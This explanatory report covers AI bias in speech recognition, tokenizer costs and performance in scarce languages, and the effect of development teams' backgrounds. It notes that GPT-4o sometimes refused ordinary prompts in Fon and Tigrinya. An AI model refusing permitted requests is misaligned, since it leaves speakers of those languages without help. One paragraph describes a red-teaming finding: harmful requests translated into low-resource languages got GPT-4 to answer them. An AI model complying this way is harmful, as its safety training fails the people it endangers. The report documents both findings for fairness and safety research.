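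Ezema and colleagues also tested how the errors affected a program that checks transcripts for good teaching habits, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. In transcripts typed by people, the program detected these habits in 26% of Black tutors' utterances and 22% of White tutors'. In Whisper's transcripts, it detected them in 20% for both groups, so the recognition errors had hidden the Black tutors' advantage. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, report that recognition failures also leave African American users feeling "othered".

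### Nine models in 2026

Many newer recognisers use a large language model as the decoder. These models learn mostly from standard written English, so they could plausibly make recognition worse for speakers of other dialects. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested this with nine models in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (April 2026). Wav2Vec2 has no language model, the three Whisper models have decoders trained on transcripts of speech, and the other five use a large language model.

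The researchers compared ethnic groups on about 26,470 recordings from Fair-Speech, in which US speakers read the same set of sentences. They compared accents on about 16,400 recordings from Common Voice. The table shows word error rates. The last column is the highest rate among seven ethnic groups divided by the lowest.

| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Indian accents | Black-to-White ratio | Highest-to-lowest ratio, seven groups |
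|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 41.6% | 26.3% | 25.2% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 17.6% | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Whisper-medium | 12.4% | 9.8% | 13.2% | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 19.0% | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.0% | 3.0% | 11.1% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 7.2% | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Granite-2B | 13.4% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
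| Granite-8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 12.9% | 1.6 | 2.3 |

Black speakers had the highest error rate of the seven groups in all nine models. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that large language models don't widen the racial gap, because the seven-group ratios were 2.3 to 3.7 for these models and 3.1 to 4.0 for Whisper.

Whisper-large-v3 has the smallest Black-to-White error ratio of the nine models, and it is the only one for which the difference between those two groups could easily be chance. Its error rate for White speakers was almost as high as its rate for Black speakers. Its seven-group ratio is much larger because it made few errors for Asian speakers (3.3%). The Qwen3 and Canary models have wider Black-to-White gaps mainly because they made far fewer errors for White speakers. Their error rates for Black speakers are close to those of the two larger Whisper models.

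The ratio of Black speakers' error rate to White speakers' isn't enough to compare speech recognition systems. Qwen3-1.7B has a ratio of 3.0 and a gap of nearly six percentage points, while Whisper-large-v3 has a gap of less than one point. Yet a Black user would get fewer errors from Qwen (8.5%) than from Whisper (10.2%). If Qwen's developers halved its error rate for White speakers to 1.4%, the ratio would double to about 6 with no change for Black speakers. Wav2Vec2 has a much lower ratio than Qwen but gets more than 40% of Black speakers' words wrong. Ginjala and colleagues therefore recommend publishing each group's error rate alongside the relative gap.

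### Words that nobody said

Whisper-large-v3, the largest of the three Whisper models, did worse than Whisper-small on Indian accents. It substituted the wrong word less often, at 8.3% of the words spoken compared with 12.9% for Whisper-small. But it inserted more words that weren't spoken, at 9.6% compared with 3.2%, and these insertions made up half of all its errors.

Some insertions changed the meaning. One speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and the model wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". In other recordings it repeated a phrase over and over. Such repetition can add many words, so a few of the 511 recordings may account for much of the increase. Still, the model's insertion rate was below 1% for US accents, and none of the five models that include a large language model had an insertion rate above 3.1% on the Indian recordings.

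Silence can cause the same problem. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted a silence a quarter as long as the recording, Whisper-small's error rate rose about fourfold for African accents and barely changed for Canadian accents. With longer silences, Whisper-large-v3's error rate fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents but rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for accents from England. A recogniser that passes a test on clean audio may have quite different error rates across groups when people pause.

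### Do newer systems close the gap?

Newer speech recognition systems have not consistently narrowed the gap between accents. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets, most of which include people who speak English as a second language. In each dataset they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the worst average results. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. It shrank significantly over time in only two datasets, and in one of those it had started to widen again.

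A newer system can be much worse than an older one for a particular accent. On one test, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier system, a version of OpenAI's Whisper, for speakers whose first language was Nkore, a Ugandan language. Meta built MMS mainly to cover more languages, not as an upgrade to Whisper.

Developers may not notice such failures because they seldom test for them. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations in the developers' technical reports and found that only 12 considered different accents at all.

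Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, tested nine models that answer spoken questions directly and found that accent made little difference. For example, with the answer options in their usual order, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered between 80% and 82% of English questions correctly whether the speaker's accent was American, British or Indian. But this task is easier than transcribing real people, because the voices were synthetic and a model can often choose the right option after mishearing a word or two.

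### What the remedies achieved

Koenecke and colleagues recommended training on more varied recordings, and Mojarad and Tang's results offer some support. Of their five recognisers, a version of Whisper was the smallest but had the largest and most diverse training data. It had the lowest error rate (28.5%, compared with 42.1% for the next best). But its error rate still rose by 12 points when speakers left out "is" or "are", about as much as the others' did. More varied recordings may therefore reduce errors for everyone and still leave speakers of a dialect at a disadvantage.

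Fine-tuning an existing recogniser needs far less data, and researchers have measured its effects more directly. The table compares the effects of four fine-tuning attempts with the effect of moving to a larger Whisper model.

| Change | Error rate for one group | Error rate for other speakers or recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues: fine-tuning on African American English from across the US | African American English: 6.5% to 6.0% | Other speakers: 5.2% to 5.2% |
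| Garg and colleagues: fine-tuning on southern recordings only | African American English: 6.5% to 6.1% | Other speakers: 5.2% to 5.5% |
| Ezema and colleagues: fine-tuning on equal amounts of Black and White tutors' speech | Black tutors: 44% to 35% | White tutors: 32% to 28% |
| Li and colleagues: fine-tuning on African American interviews | Other interviews in the collection: 34% to 27% | Princeville documentary: 29% to 82% |
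| Ginjala and colleagues: Whisper-medium to Whisper-large-v3 | Black speakers: 12.4% to 10.2% | Indian accents: 13.2% to 19.0% |

The first two results come from Google researchers, who had very little transcribed African American English. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*, Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to detect the dialect from audio. They used it with rough location data to pick about 8.5 million voice queries, which a larger model transcribed. Fine-tuning a speech recognizer on all of these queries cut the relative gap in errors between the dialect and other speech from 25% to about 15%.

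Using only the 3 million southern queries cut the gap further, to 11%. Garg and colleagues take this as evidence that careful selection matters more than quantity. But both groups had more errors than with the full set. The gap narrowed because other speakers' results worsened, which is a mild case of levelling down. The classifier also helped select the test recordings, so the results don't show how well the method works for speakers the classifier fails to detect.

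Balanced fine-tuning of the recogniser helped both groups of tutors and narrowed the gap between them from 12 points to 7. It also made the program that checks teaching habits more accurate for Black tutors and no less accurate for White tutors. Ezema and colleagues also tried leaving the recogniser unchanged and training that program on faulty transcripts instead. This barely helped Black tutors and made the results less accurate for White tutors, so correcting the recogniser worked better.

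Li and colleagues had expected the fine-tuned model to do better on the documentary, since it had trained on interviews from the same town. They conclude that the gains from fine-tuning may not carry over to other recordings. A developer who fine-tuned on such a narrow collection and tested only on held-out interviews from it would have missed this.

Changing the encoder is promising, but the evidence is indirect. Some encoders compress the audio more than others before passing it to the decoder, and heavy compression may discard details that distinguish accents. Among three models of similar size, the error rate for the worst accent was 1.8 times that for the best with light compression, 2.0 times with medium compression and 3.3 times with heavy compression. Ginjala and colleagues think the encoder matters more than the size of the language model. Of the two Granite models, which share an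 encoder design, the one with the larger language model had a higher error rate for African accents (16.1% versus 10.0%).

But the models were also trained on different data, which could explain some of these differences. The order reversed for ethnic groups, where the heavily compressed model had a lower ratio than the lightly compressed one. None of these studies measured the effect of changing only the encoder's compression.

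Reporting results by group can reveal hidden errors but doesn't correct them. It revealed such errors in the pruned recognisers that Kolluri and colleagues tested. Whisper-large-v3 has a lower error rate than Whisper-medium on Common Voice as a whole (11.0% compared with 12.6%), but a higher one for Indian accents.

Companies often don't know which dialect a customer speaks. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who worked on Amazon's Alexa, propose first finding the groups of speakers with poor results and then directing improvements at them. Those groups can change with the model, so a company that switches models has to repeat the search. On the Fair-Speech dataset, people aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate of any age group with Whisper-large-v3 (11.4%) and the lowest with Qwen3-1.7B (2.8%).

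## What happens to languages that are scarce in the training data?

African American English is a dialect of the language that dominates AI training data, but most of the world's 7,000 or so languages hardly appear in those data. This is representation bias. Besides leading to wrong answers, it can make a model several times as expensive to use in a scarce language, and often nobody has tested how well or how safely the model works in that language.

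### Pages and speakers

Many developers train language models on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The table shows figures from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) for one of Common Crawl's 2026 archives. The numbers of speakers include second-language speakers.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of archived pages |
|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41% |
| German | 135 | 6.0% |
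| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 5.0% |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001% |

Tagalog has more than 200 times as many speakers as Icelandic but only about a quarter as many pages, because much of the Philippine web is in English. The shares for languages in non-Latin scripts are probably too low, since the software that identifies a page's language is less reliable for them. Common Crawl worked with language communities to build *CommonLID* (2026), a test of such software in 109 languages.

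Estimates of English's share of the web vary widely. W3Techs (2026) finds English on 49.7% of the websites whose language it knows. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* puts English at 20% of web pages, barely ahead of Chinese at 19%. If the lower figure is right, the archive is much more English than the web is, and Common Crawl acknowledges a bias towards English. Either way, a model trained on the archive learns from the archive's mix of languages.

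In 2020, Pratik Joshi and colleagues sorted roughly 2,500 languages into six classes, from 0 to 5, by how much labelled data and unlabelled text existed for each. Most were in class 0, and only seven, including English, Chinese and Arabic, were in class 5. Researchers still use these classes, although the counts behind them are six years old.

The shortage often begins before anyone collects data. More than 80% of people in Senegal speak Wolof, but Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* that whole generations were schooled entirely in French. Few people follow the official Wolof spelling rules, so even the text that exists on social media is spelled inconsistently. Only 32 of more than 1,900 research papers in a survey of African language technology dealt with Wolof.

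### How a tokenizer divides up a language

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these pieces using a fixed vocabulary. To build that vocabulary, developers usually start with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. They find the pair of pieces that appears side by side most often in a sample of text, merge it into a new piece, add that to the vocabulary, and repeat until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, a long English word such as "government" becomes a single token, while a common word in a scarce language may stay split into several tokens.

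The token premium measures the difference:

token premium = tokens for a text in the language / tokens for the same text in English

In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) measured premiums using professional translations of the same news articles. Serval's firm has built its own French tokenizer. The table shows the premiums for five languages on six tokenizers.

| Language | OpenAI | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Mistral |
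|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

Across 124 translations, the median tokenization premium was between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. Hindi has far more text online than Wolof, but its premium on Qwen3 is more than twice as high. Wolof news uses the Latin alphabet, so the tokenizer can reuse pieces from English and French. Each Hindi letter takes three bytes, and a tokenizer that has learned few Hindi combinations splits words almost into single letters.

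Languages written in the Latin alphabet can still have a high premium. Yoruba uses Latin letters with accents and dots. On OpenAI's tokenizer, its premium was 2.37 in programming lessons that Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) translated for *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, and 3.14 in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026). The lessons kept error names in English, which probably lowered the first figure.

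Closely related languages can also have different premiums. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, tested 25 pairings of Indian languages and scripts. On the tokenizer OpenAI has used since GPT-4o, the premium was 1.72 for Bengali but 5.01 for Odia, which is spoken in a neighbouring region and has its own script. For Santali it was 13.7, slightly higher than on the older GPT-4 tokenizer.

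A premium compares languages on the same tokenizer, so you can't use it to tell which tokenizer uses the fewest tokens. Anthropic's current tokenizer has a French premium of 1.45, lower than Llama 3's. But it used 84,000 tokens for the English articles, while the others used 52,000 to 54,000.

### What a premium of 2 costs

Suppose a company charges $2 per million input tokens, and a report takes 50,000 tokens in English. Processing the English version costs 10 cents. In a language with a premium of 2, the same report takes 100,000 tokens and costs 20 cents.

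The user can also fit less content into the model's context window, which is the limited number of tokens it can process at once. If the limit is 128,000 tokens, two English reports fit, with room for questions, but only one report fits in the other language. The window holds as much content in that language as 64,000 tokens would in English, or only about 54,000 with the Yoruba premium that Roy and colleagues measured.

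Long conversations also fill the context window sooner in these languages. If each exchange adds 5,000 tokens in English and the program resends the whole conversation every time, the window is full after 25 exchanges. In a language that needs twice as many tokens for the same text, it is full after 12.

The difference in price can grow when a provider charges a higher rate for long prompts. Serval notes that Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro on prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 on longer ones. Three of the English reports come to 150,000 tokens and cost $0.30. The same three in the other language come to 300,000 tokens and cost $1.20, so a premium of 2 quadruples the price.

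The choice of model can affect cost more than the premium does. Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly cost of an imaginary customer service bot that handles 100,000 chats. With GPT-4o, it would cost 56,640 rupees in English and 283,601 in Odia. With a model from the Indian company Sarvam, it would cost about 5,100 rupees in Odia, less than a tenth of the cost of GPT-4o in English. Arimbur and colleagues did not compare the quality of the answers.

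A high premium doesn't necessarily make answers worse. Serval cites research on 16 African languages that found lower accuracy where words broke into more tokens. But languages that break into many tokens also tend to have little training text, so either could be the cause. A controlled comparison of 18 languages, described below, found no conclusive link between token counts and lost accuracy.

### Why equal data doesn't make the premiums equal

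Unequal amounts of training data explain part of the premium. Serval trained small tokenizers on mixtures of English and French, keeping the total amount of text fixed. The French premium fell from about 1.82 with no French to 1.17 with 25% French. Adding more French after that hardly helped French and made English less efficient.

In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 single-language tokenizers across 97 languages, using 300 megabytes of text for each language. Even with the same amount of data, method and vocabulary size, the number of tokens needed for the same content varied widely between languages.

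They then tested possible reasons for these differences. Some languages might have had less suitable training text, so for seven languages with high token counts they retrained the tokenizers on translations that matched English text. Token counts fell by only about 1%. Giving every language a larger vocabulary reduced the counts but did not significantly narrow the differences between languages.

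Two changes narrowed the differences between languages. The first gave each language its own vocabulary size, so that a language that needs a larger vocabulary gets one. The second let tokens cross the spaces between words. Most tokenizers forbid this, which affects languages differently because some use many more spaces than others for the same content. The remaining differences were related to how long the same text is in each language and how many bytes each character takes.

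Collecting more Khmer text will therefore reduce the number of extra tokens Khmer needs only up to a point. Reducing it further requires changing the tokenizer's design. Arnett and colleagues didn't train language models with their tokenizers, so they could not say whether these changes would also improve a model's answers.

### Have the strongest models closed the gap?

In widely used languages, the strongest models now perform nearly as well as they do in English. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, after two medical experts had checked and corrected every translation. On multiple-choice and logic questions, the five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six better-resourced languages. When GPT-5.4 wrote full answers, it scored about the same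 in both groups of languages (4.35 and 4.31 out of 5).

None of the open-source or medically specialised models averaged more than 60% in the three scarcer languages, while the proprietary models averaged 79% to 84%. Across all 14 models, accuracy was 6 points lower in Thai than in English, 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 points lower in Zulu. A clinic that needs to run an open model on its own computers can't use GPT-5.4's results to judge how well that model will work.

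Two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B, both averaged about 65% across the nine languages, but Qwen's score dropped 27 points in the scarcer languages, while Gemma's dropped 10.

Burkert and colleagues had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then scored how closely the result matched the original on a scale from 0 to 1. German averaged 0.88, while Fijian averaged 0.29 and Quechua 0.30. A language's score had a correlation of 0.86 with its share of web pages, measured on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was almost as strong outside the Indo-European family, so similarity to English doesn't explain it.

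The gap between scarce and well-resourced languages is shrinking. The typical score for the ten scarcest languages rose from 0.33 for the oldest models, from May 2024, to 0.51 for the newest, from June 2026. The best recent models reach about 0.74. Well-resourced languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had little room to improve.

This progress is uneven across developers. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 out of 100 on well-resourced languages and 75.4 on African and South American ones. The next-best model on those scarcer languages scored 43.7. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that even the largest models in six families scored only 60% to 69% in the scarcest languages on a test where guessing scores 50%. Gemma 4 scored 98.9% in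 the best-resourced languages before post-training. Post-training lowered scores everywhere, but most in scarce languages.

Models lose some comprehension even in languages with plenty of training data. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models the same articles in 18 languages and asked the same questions, always requiring answers in English. Changing only the article's language lowered scores by 17% on average. Scores fell by most of that amount even for Portuguese, which has plenty of training data, and fell less for Swahili than for Portuguese.

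The scoring may exaggerate this loss because it counted words shared with an English reference answer, and a model that reads an English article can reuse the article's wording. But human judges who compared pairs of answers also preferred the one from the better-resourced language in 61.6% of the cases where they had a preference.

### Languages without tests

The scarcest language in *HealMed* is Zulu, which is still better supported than most African languages. In their *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Azime, Alabi and colleagues judged 15 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages, including Zulu, "fully ready" for AI safety tests, based on web text, translation quality, number of speakers and national AI policy. They judged another 43 partly ready. The rest had no standard translation test, so nobody could compare how well models handle them.

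Their figures for model accuracy come from older models. GPT-4.1, for example, averaged 81 out of 100 in English and 67 across 14 African languages. When they prompted GPT-4o in languages such as Fon and Tigrinya, it often replied in the wrong language, usually English, or refused to answer. The newer results above suggest that current models do better, but those tests mostly omit languages like Fon.

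Safety training can also fail in a scarce language. Developers mainly use English examples to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. In 2023, Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. For 79% of the requests, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of the four languages, compared with under 1% in English. GPT-4 understood the requests well enough to answer them, but its training to refuse did not carry over. That model is several generations old, and developers may have fixed the problem in some languages, but they can't know without testing each one.

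The easiest way to make such a test is to translate an English one, but this can distort the result. *HealMed* tested the same models on machine translations and on versions corrected by experts. The experts had rated the machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, yet correcting them changed accuracy by an average of 5.8 percentage points in Zulu and 4.9 in Thai, raising it on some sets of questions and lowering it on others. These changes are as large as the gap between languages for the best models, so an uncorrected test can't show whether that gap has closed.

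Automatically generated questions can also understate the gap. In da Silva and Eicher's study, the loss was about twice as large on questions people wrote as on questions a program generated.

### Giving small languages a larger share

Developers can't quickly create more text in a scarce language, but they can show the model the existing text more often. A common method samples each language in proportion to n^α, where n is the amount of text and α is a number between 0 and 1:

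share of language i = nᵢ^α / (n₁^α + n₂^α + …)

Suppose one language has 1,000 units of text and another has 1. At α = 1, the model trains on them in proportion to those amounts, so the small language's share is 1/1,001, or 0.1%. At α = 0.3, the large language counts as 1,000^0.3, or about 7.9, and the small one still counts as 1, so the small language's share is 1/8.9, or about 11%.

The cost is repetition. If training uses 1,001 units in total, the model has to go through the small language's text many times.

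| α | Share of the small language | Passes through its text | Passes through the large language's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 8 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 31 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 11.2% | 112 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 50% | 500 | 0.50 |

Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating text up to about four times works nearly as well as using new text, but that the benefit of further repetition fades. A model trained on the same page 112 times mostly memorises it. Developers can limit memorisation by capping how often text is repeated, but the scarcest languages then make up a smaller share of the training data.

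Languages also share a model's limited capacity. In 2019, Facebook researchers trained XLM-R on 100 languages with α = 0.3. Adding languages at first helped the scarce ones, because the model could apply what it had learned from the others. Beyond a certain number, adding more made results worse overall unless the researchers made the model larger. Today's largest models have far more capacity, which may be one reason they lose less accuracy in scarce languages than small models do.

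### Adding a language to an existing model

Most organisations that work on a scarce language can't afford to train a large model from scratch, but they can continue training an existing model on text in that language. The model keeps much of its general knowledge, though it may get worse at other languages if the new text doesn't include some of them.

Results vary. Azime and colleagues include Lugha-Llama, a model that its developers adapted to African languages in this way, in their comparison. It averaged 21 out of 100 on 14 African languages, while Gemma 2, a general model of similar size, averaged 40. But Lugha-Llama also scored only 31 in English, compared with 70 for Gemma 2, so its low scores may be partly because nobody had trained it to follow instructions.

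Continued training normally keeps the old tokenizer, so the premium stays the same. Adding tokens to the vocabulary helps less than one might expect. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokenizer in a simple way, the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43.

Redesigning the whole vocabulary can achieve much more. Sarvam's newest tokenizer has a premium of 1.43 for Odia and 1.81 for Santali, and no premium above 2.5 for any of the 25 Indian combinations that Arimbur and colleagues tested. But a model has to learn what each new token means, so a new vocabulary requires extensive retraining.

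A tokenizer's vocabulary also has limited space. Sarvam's first tokenizer had about 68,000 tokens and worked very well for Bengali (1.11) but badly for Urdu (7.41). The newer one has about 262,000 and handles both. Serval's French tokenizer uses 11.5% fewer tokens than Mistral's on French text, but 30% more on Spanish and 38% more on German.

Developers can also make training text by translating English or by asking a model to write in the scarce language. But models translate worst into the languages with the least text, so this method works worst for the languages that most need it. Burkert and colleagues decided that translations into the scarcest languages weren't yet good enough even for measuring tokenizers. A model trained on such text would learn the translator's mistakes, and the text would describe American or British life even when it was written in, say, Fijian.

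A small amount of careful human translation, matched with English, may help a language more than a large amount of web text. Maltese has the same share of web pages as Kinyarwanda, 0.003%, but it scored about 0.74 for translation, far above what its share would predict. Burkert and colleagues think this is because Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which brings professional translations and steady investment.

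### Who controls the data

Most remedies depend on speakers providing text or recordings. In Mozilla's Common Voice, the best-known speech project, volunteers read sentences aloud and check one another's recordings. For its MMS system, Meta used recordings of people reading the New Testament in more than 1,100 languages. These covered many languages with no other transcribed speech, but scripture is a narrow sample of how people talk, and many of the recordings were of men. In 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, which covers more than 1,600 languages. To build it, Meta also worked with local organisations that paid native speakers to record themselves.

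Volunteers who donate voice recordings to Mozilla's Common Voice lose control over how they are used, because Mozilla has released the recordings into the public domain. A university can use them to build a free dictation tool, but a company can also use them to build a product and sell it to the people who made the recordings. Azime and colleagues recommend that communities take charge of collecting and checking text in their own languages, partly because speakers know which text reflects their values and social norms.

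Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of transcribed speech in about ten days and built its own speech recogniser. It declined to give the recordings to large technology companies, and its licence allows only uses that benefit Māori. The most widely used products may therefore work less well in Māori than they could with the recordings. Te Hiku Media could accept that risk because it had the engineers to build an alternative. Most communities whose languages are scarce in training data don't have those engineers.

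## Do homogeneous development teams produce biased systems?

Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser exists because a Māori broadcaster decided to build one. Many researchers claim more broadly that a team whose members have similar backgrounds will tend to build systems that work worse for everyone else, an effect called team-related bias.

*Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019) is the best-known statement of the claim that homogeneous teams produce biased systems. It describes bias in AI products and discrimination in AI workplaces as "two versions of the same problem", joined by a feedback loop. One of its examples is Amazon's résumé scorer, which reproduced the imbalance of the industry it came from.

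Later writers often state the claim as fact. Vakali and Tantalaki write that so much technology suits able-bodied White men because most developers are able-bodied White men, and that people overestimate how much of the world resembles them. Manerba (2024), in *Eliciting Discrimination Risks in Algorithmic Systems*, notes that a large 2021 review listed "modeler diversity" among the possible sources of bias. These works review other research or propose theories, but don't compare products built by different kinds of team.

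### Who works in AI

AI teams don't mirror the population. According to LinkedIn data in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026), women got 26% of new AI jobs in the United States in 2025 but half of new jobs in other occupations. Men got 82% of new jobs as "member of technical staff", a title that AI labs use for many researchers and engineers. About half of data annotators, who label training examples, were women. Median pay was $51,000 for annotators and $223,000 for technical staff.

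LinkedIn also reports that women hold 13% of top executive AI jobs at AI companies across 27 countries. The think tank interface found fewer women in the more specialised AI roles in the European Union.

Women's share of AI authors and inventors has been flat since 2010 in almost all of the 21 countries covered by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which do not include China. It ranges from 17.5% in Japan to 32% in Saudi Arabia, and is 28% in the United States. The figures for race in *Discriminating Systems* are older and cover whole companies. Black employees made up 2.5% of Google's workforce and 4% of Facebook's and Microsoft's.

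Facial analysis has become much better at classifying darker-skinned women, and translation has improved for languages with little training data, while the sex ratio among researchers has hardly changed. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the claim that homogeneous teams produce biased systems. Sex is only one part of a team's background, but something other than hiring must have produced most of those gains.

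### How a team's background could reach its product

Teams choose which problems to work on. West and colleagues argue that a risk assessment should sometimes lead developers not to build a system, and they object to tools that claim to detect people's sexuality from photographs. A team with gay members might have been less likely to start building such a tool.

Developers also test for the failures they can imagine. Joy Buolamwini began to study facial analysis after software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. A colleague with lighter skin could have used the same software for years without noticing the problem. But a team's makeup is only loosely linked to what it tests, since a homogeneous team can test carefully for people unlike its members and a varied team can still forget its users. Practitioners quoted in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) treat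 a homogeneous team and inattention to the variety of users as separate warning signs.

Developers also define the labels. For example, a developer who wants to detect "offensive" posts writes instructions defining what counts as offensive, and annotators apply them. About half of annotators are women, while technical staff are mostly men, so a fairly gender-balanced group may be applying definitions that a mostly male group wrote.

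Finally, a company has to take complaints seriously. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji reported that Amazon's software often misclassified darker-skinned women, Amazon tried to discredit their research. West and colleagues see this as the same prejudice the research had criticised, since both researchers are women of colour. But companies attack unwelcome findings from all sorts of people, so we can't infer Amazon's motive from this case.

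A company may never receive some complaints about its AI system. *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (Shorenstein Center, 2026) surveyed more than 5,000 US adults and found that women were less likely than men to use AI regularly. A company that learns about faults mainly from its heaviest users will therefore hear less from women.

### An experiment with 400 engineers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test of the claim, a randomised experiment on whether biased predictions come mainly from biased programmers or from biased data. About 400 engineers took part. Most were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a university and had 1.2 years of work experience on average. Another 60 were freelancers with nearly four years.

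Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of biographical details that appear on a job application. The program made predictions for 20,000 people who weren't in the training data. The researchers had everyone's real score from an international survey of adult skills, so they could measure the errors exactly. They also gave each program pairs of profiles that were identical except for sex, and compared the predictions.

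The researchers randomly assigned engineers to four conditions, three of which used training data with a realistic sampling problem. The registered plan, also titled *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), calls this data a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths. A program trained on it would tend to underrate women.

| Training data | Additional help | Result |
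|---|---|---|
| Representative sample | None | Less bias, and engineers put in more hours |
| Biased sample | None | The baseline for comparison |
| Biased sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mainly because they were less erratic, not because they were less biased |
| Biased sample | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting for biased samples | Less bias from engineers who understood the paper, but most didn't follow it and did worse than with the reminder alone |

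Most of the bias came from the training data. Engineers also worked harder when they had better data, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the data's benefit.

The researchers also varied the rewards. The bootcamp task was graded homework, and they randomly assigned students a higher or lower pass mark and more or less extra credit for accuracy. Rewards had a larger effect on engineers with representative data. That makes sense, since an extra hour of work can improve accuracy more when the data is representative.

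Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers who were women, members of minorities, or low scorers on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers wrote less biased programs. VentureBeat reported that White men were the worst at reducing bias, then corrected its article because it had misread the paper.

### Why averaging helped

The engineers' backgrounds did affect which mistakes they made. Two men's programs tended to be wrong about the same people, while the errors in a man's program and a woman's program were unrelated. Averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's therefore gave better results than averaging those of two men's programs.

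A little arithmetic shows why. If two programs are each typically wrong by 10 points, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then the average of their predictions is typically wrong by

10 × √((1 + r) / 2)

If the errors are unrelated (r = 0), this is about 7 points. If their correlation is 0.8, it is 9.5, so the second program adds almost nothing.

This is a real advantage of a mixed team, but only in accuracy. If both programs rate women 5 points too low, their average will too, however different their other errors are. Since men and women wrote equally biased programs, averaging their programs would not be expected to remove the bias.

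Few companies combine their staff's work this way. A team usually writes one program together, and a confident colleague may talk the others out of a good idea.

### What a homework assignment can't show

The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that programmers' prejudices pass directly into their code. We can learn much less from it about product decisions, because the researchers had already made most of them. They chose the problem, supplied the data and defined the right answer. They also graded the programs on a representative sample, so an engineer who ignored women's results lost marks. A company that tests its product on the same skewed data it used for training gives its engineers no such incentive.

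Each engineer also worked alone. The usual argument for diverse teams is that somebody will notice a problem and tell the others, which can't happen in a team of one.

The result for race is also weaker than the result for sex. Only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, so each condition had about five. An experiment with so few could easily miss a substantial difference.

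Two studies from 2026 come closer to how teams work, but neither provides strong evidence. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) randomly paired 54 software engineering students and asked them to rank 24 proposed features for a bank's loan software. Eight features would promote fairness, eight were neutral and eight would threaten it, such as one that gave extra scrutiny to applicants from low-income neighbourhoods.

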